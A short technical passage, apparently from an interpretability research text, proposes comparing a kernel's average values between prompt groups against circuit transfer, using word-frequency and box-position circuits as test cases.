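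Transfer, meaning whether a circuit found on one group of prompts works on another, is a better reference than circuit overlap, provided that researchers keep only the selected edges and repeat the extraction. Transfer is measured between groups of prompts and the kernel between two inputs, so the fairest comparison uses the kernel's average value between groups. The most useful tests are the clearest cases, such as circuits for common and rare words, which overlap only partly but do the same job, and some circuits for the third and eighth boxes, which fail on each other's prompts. If the kernel reflects mechanisms, its average should be about as high between common and rare words as within each group, and lower between those two box positions than within each.
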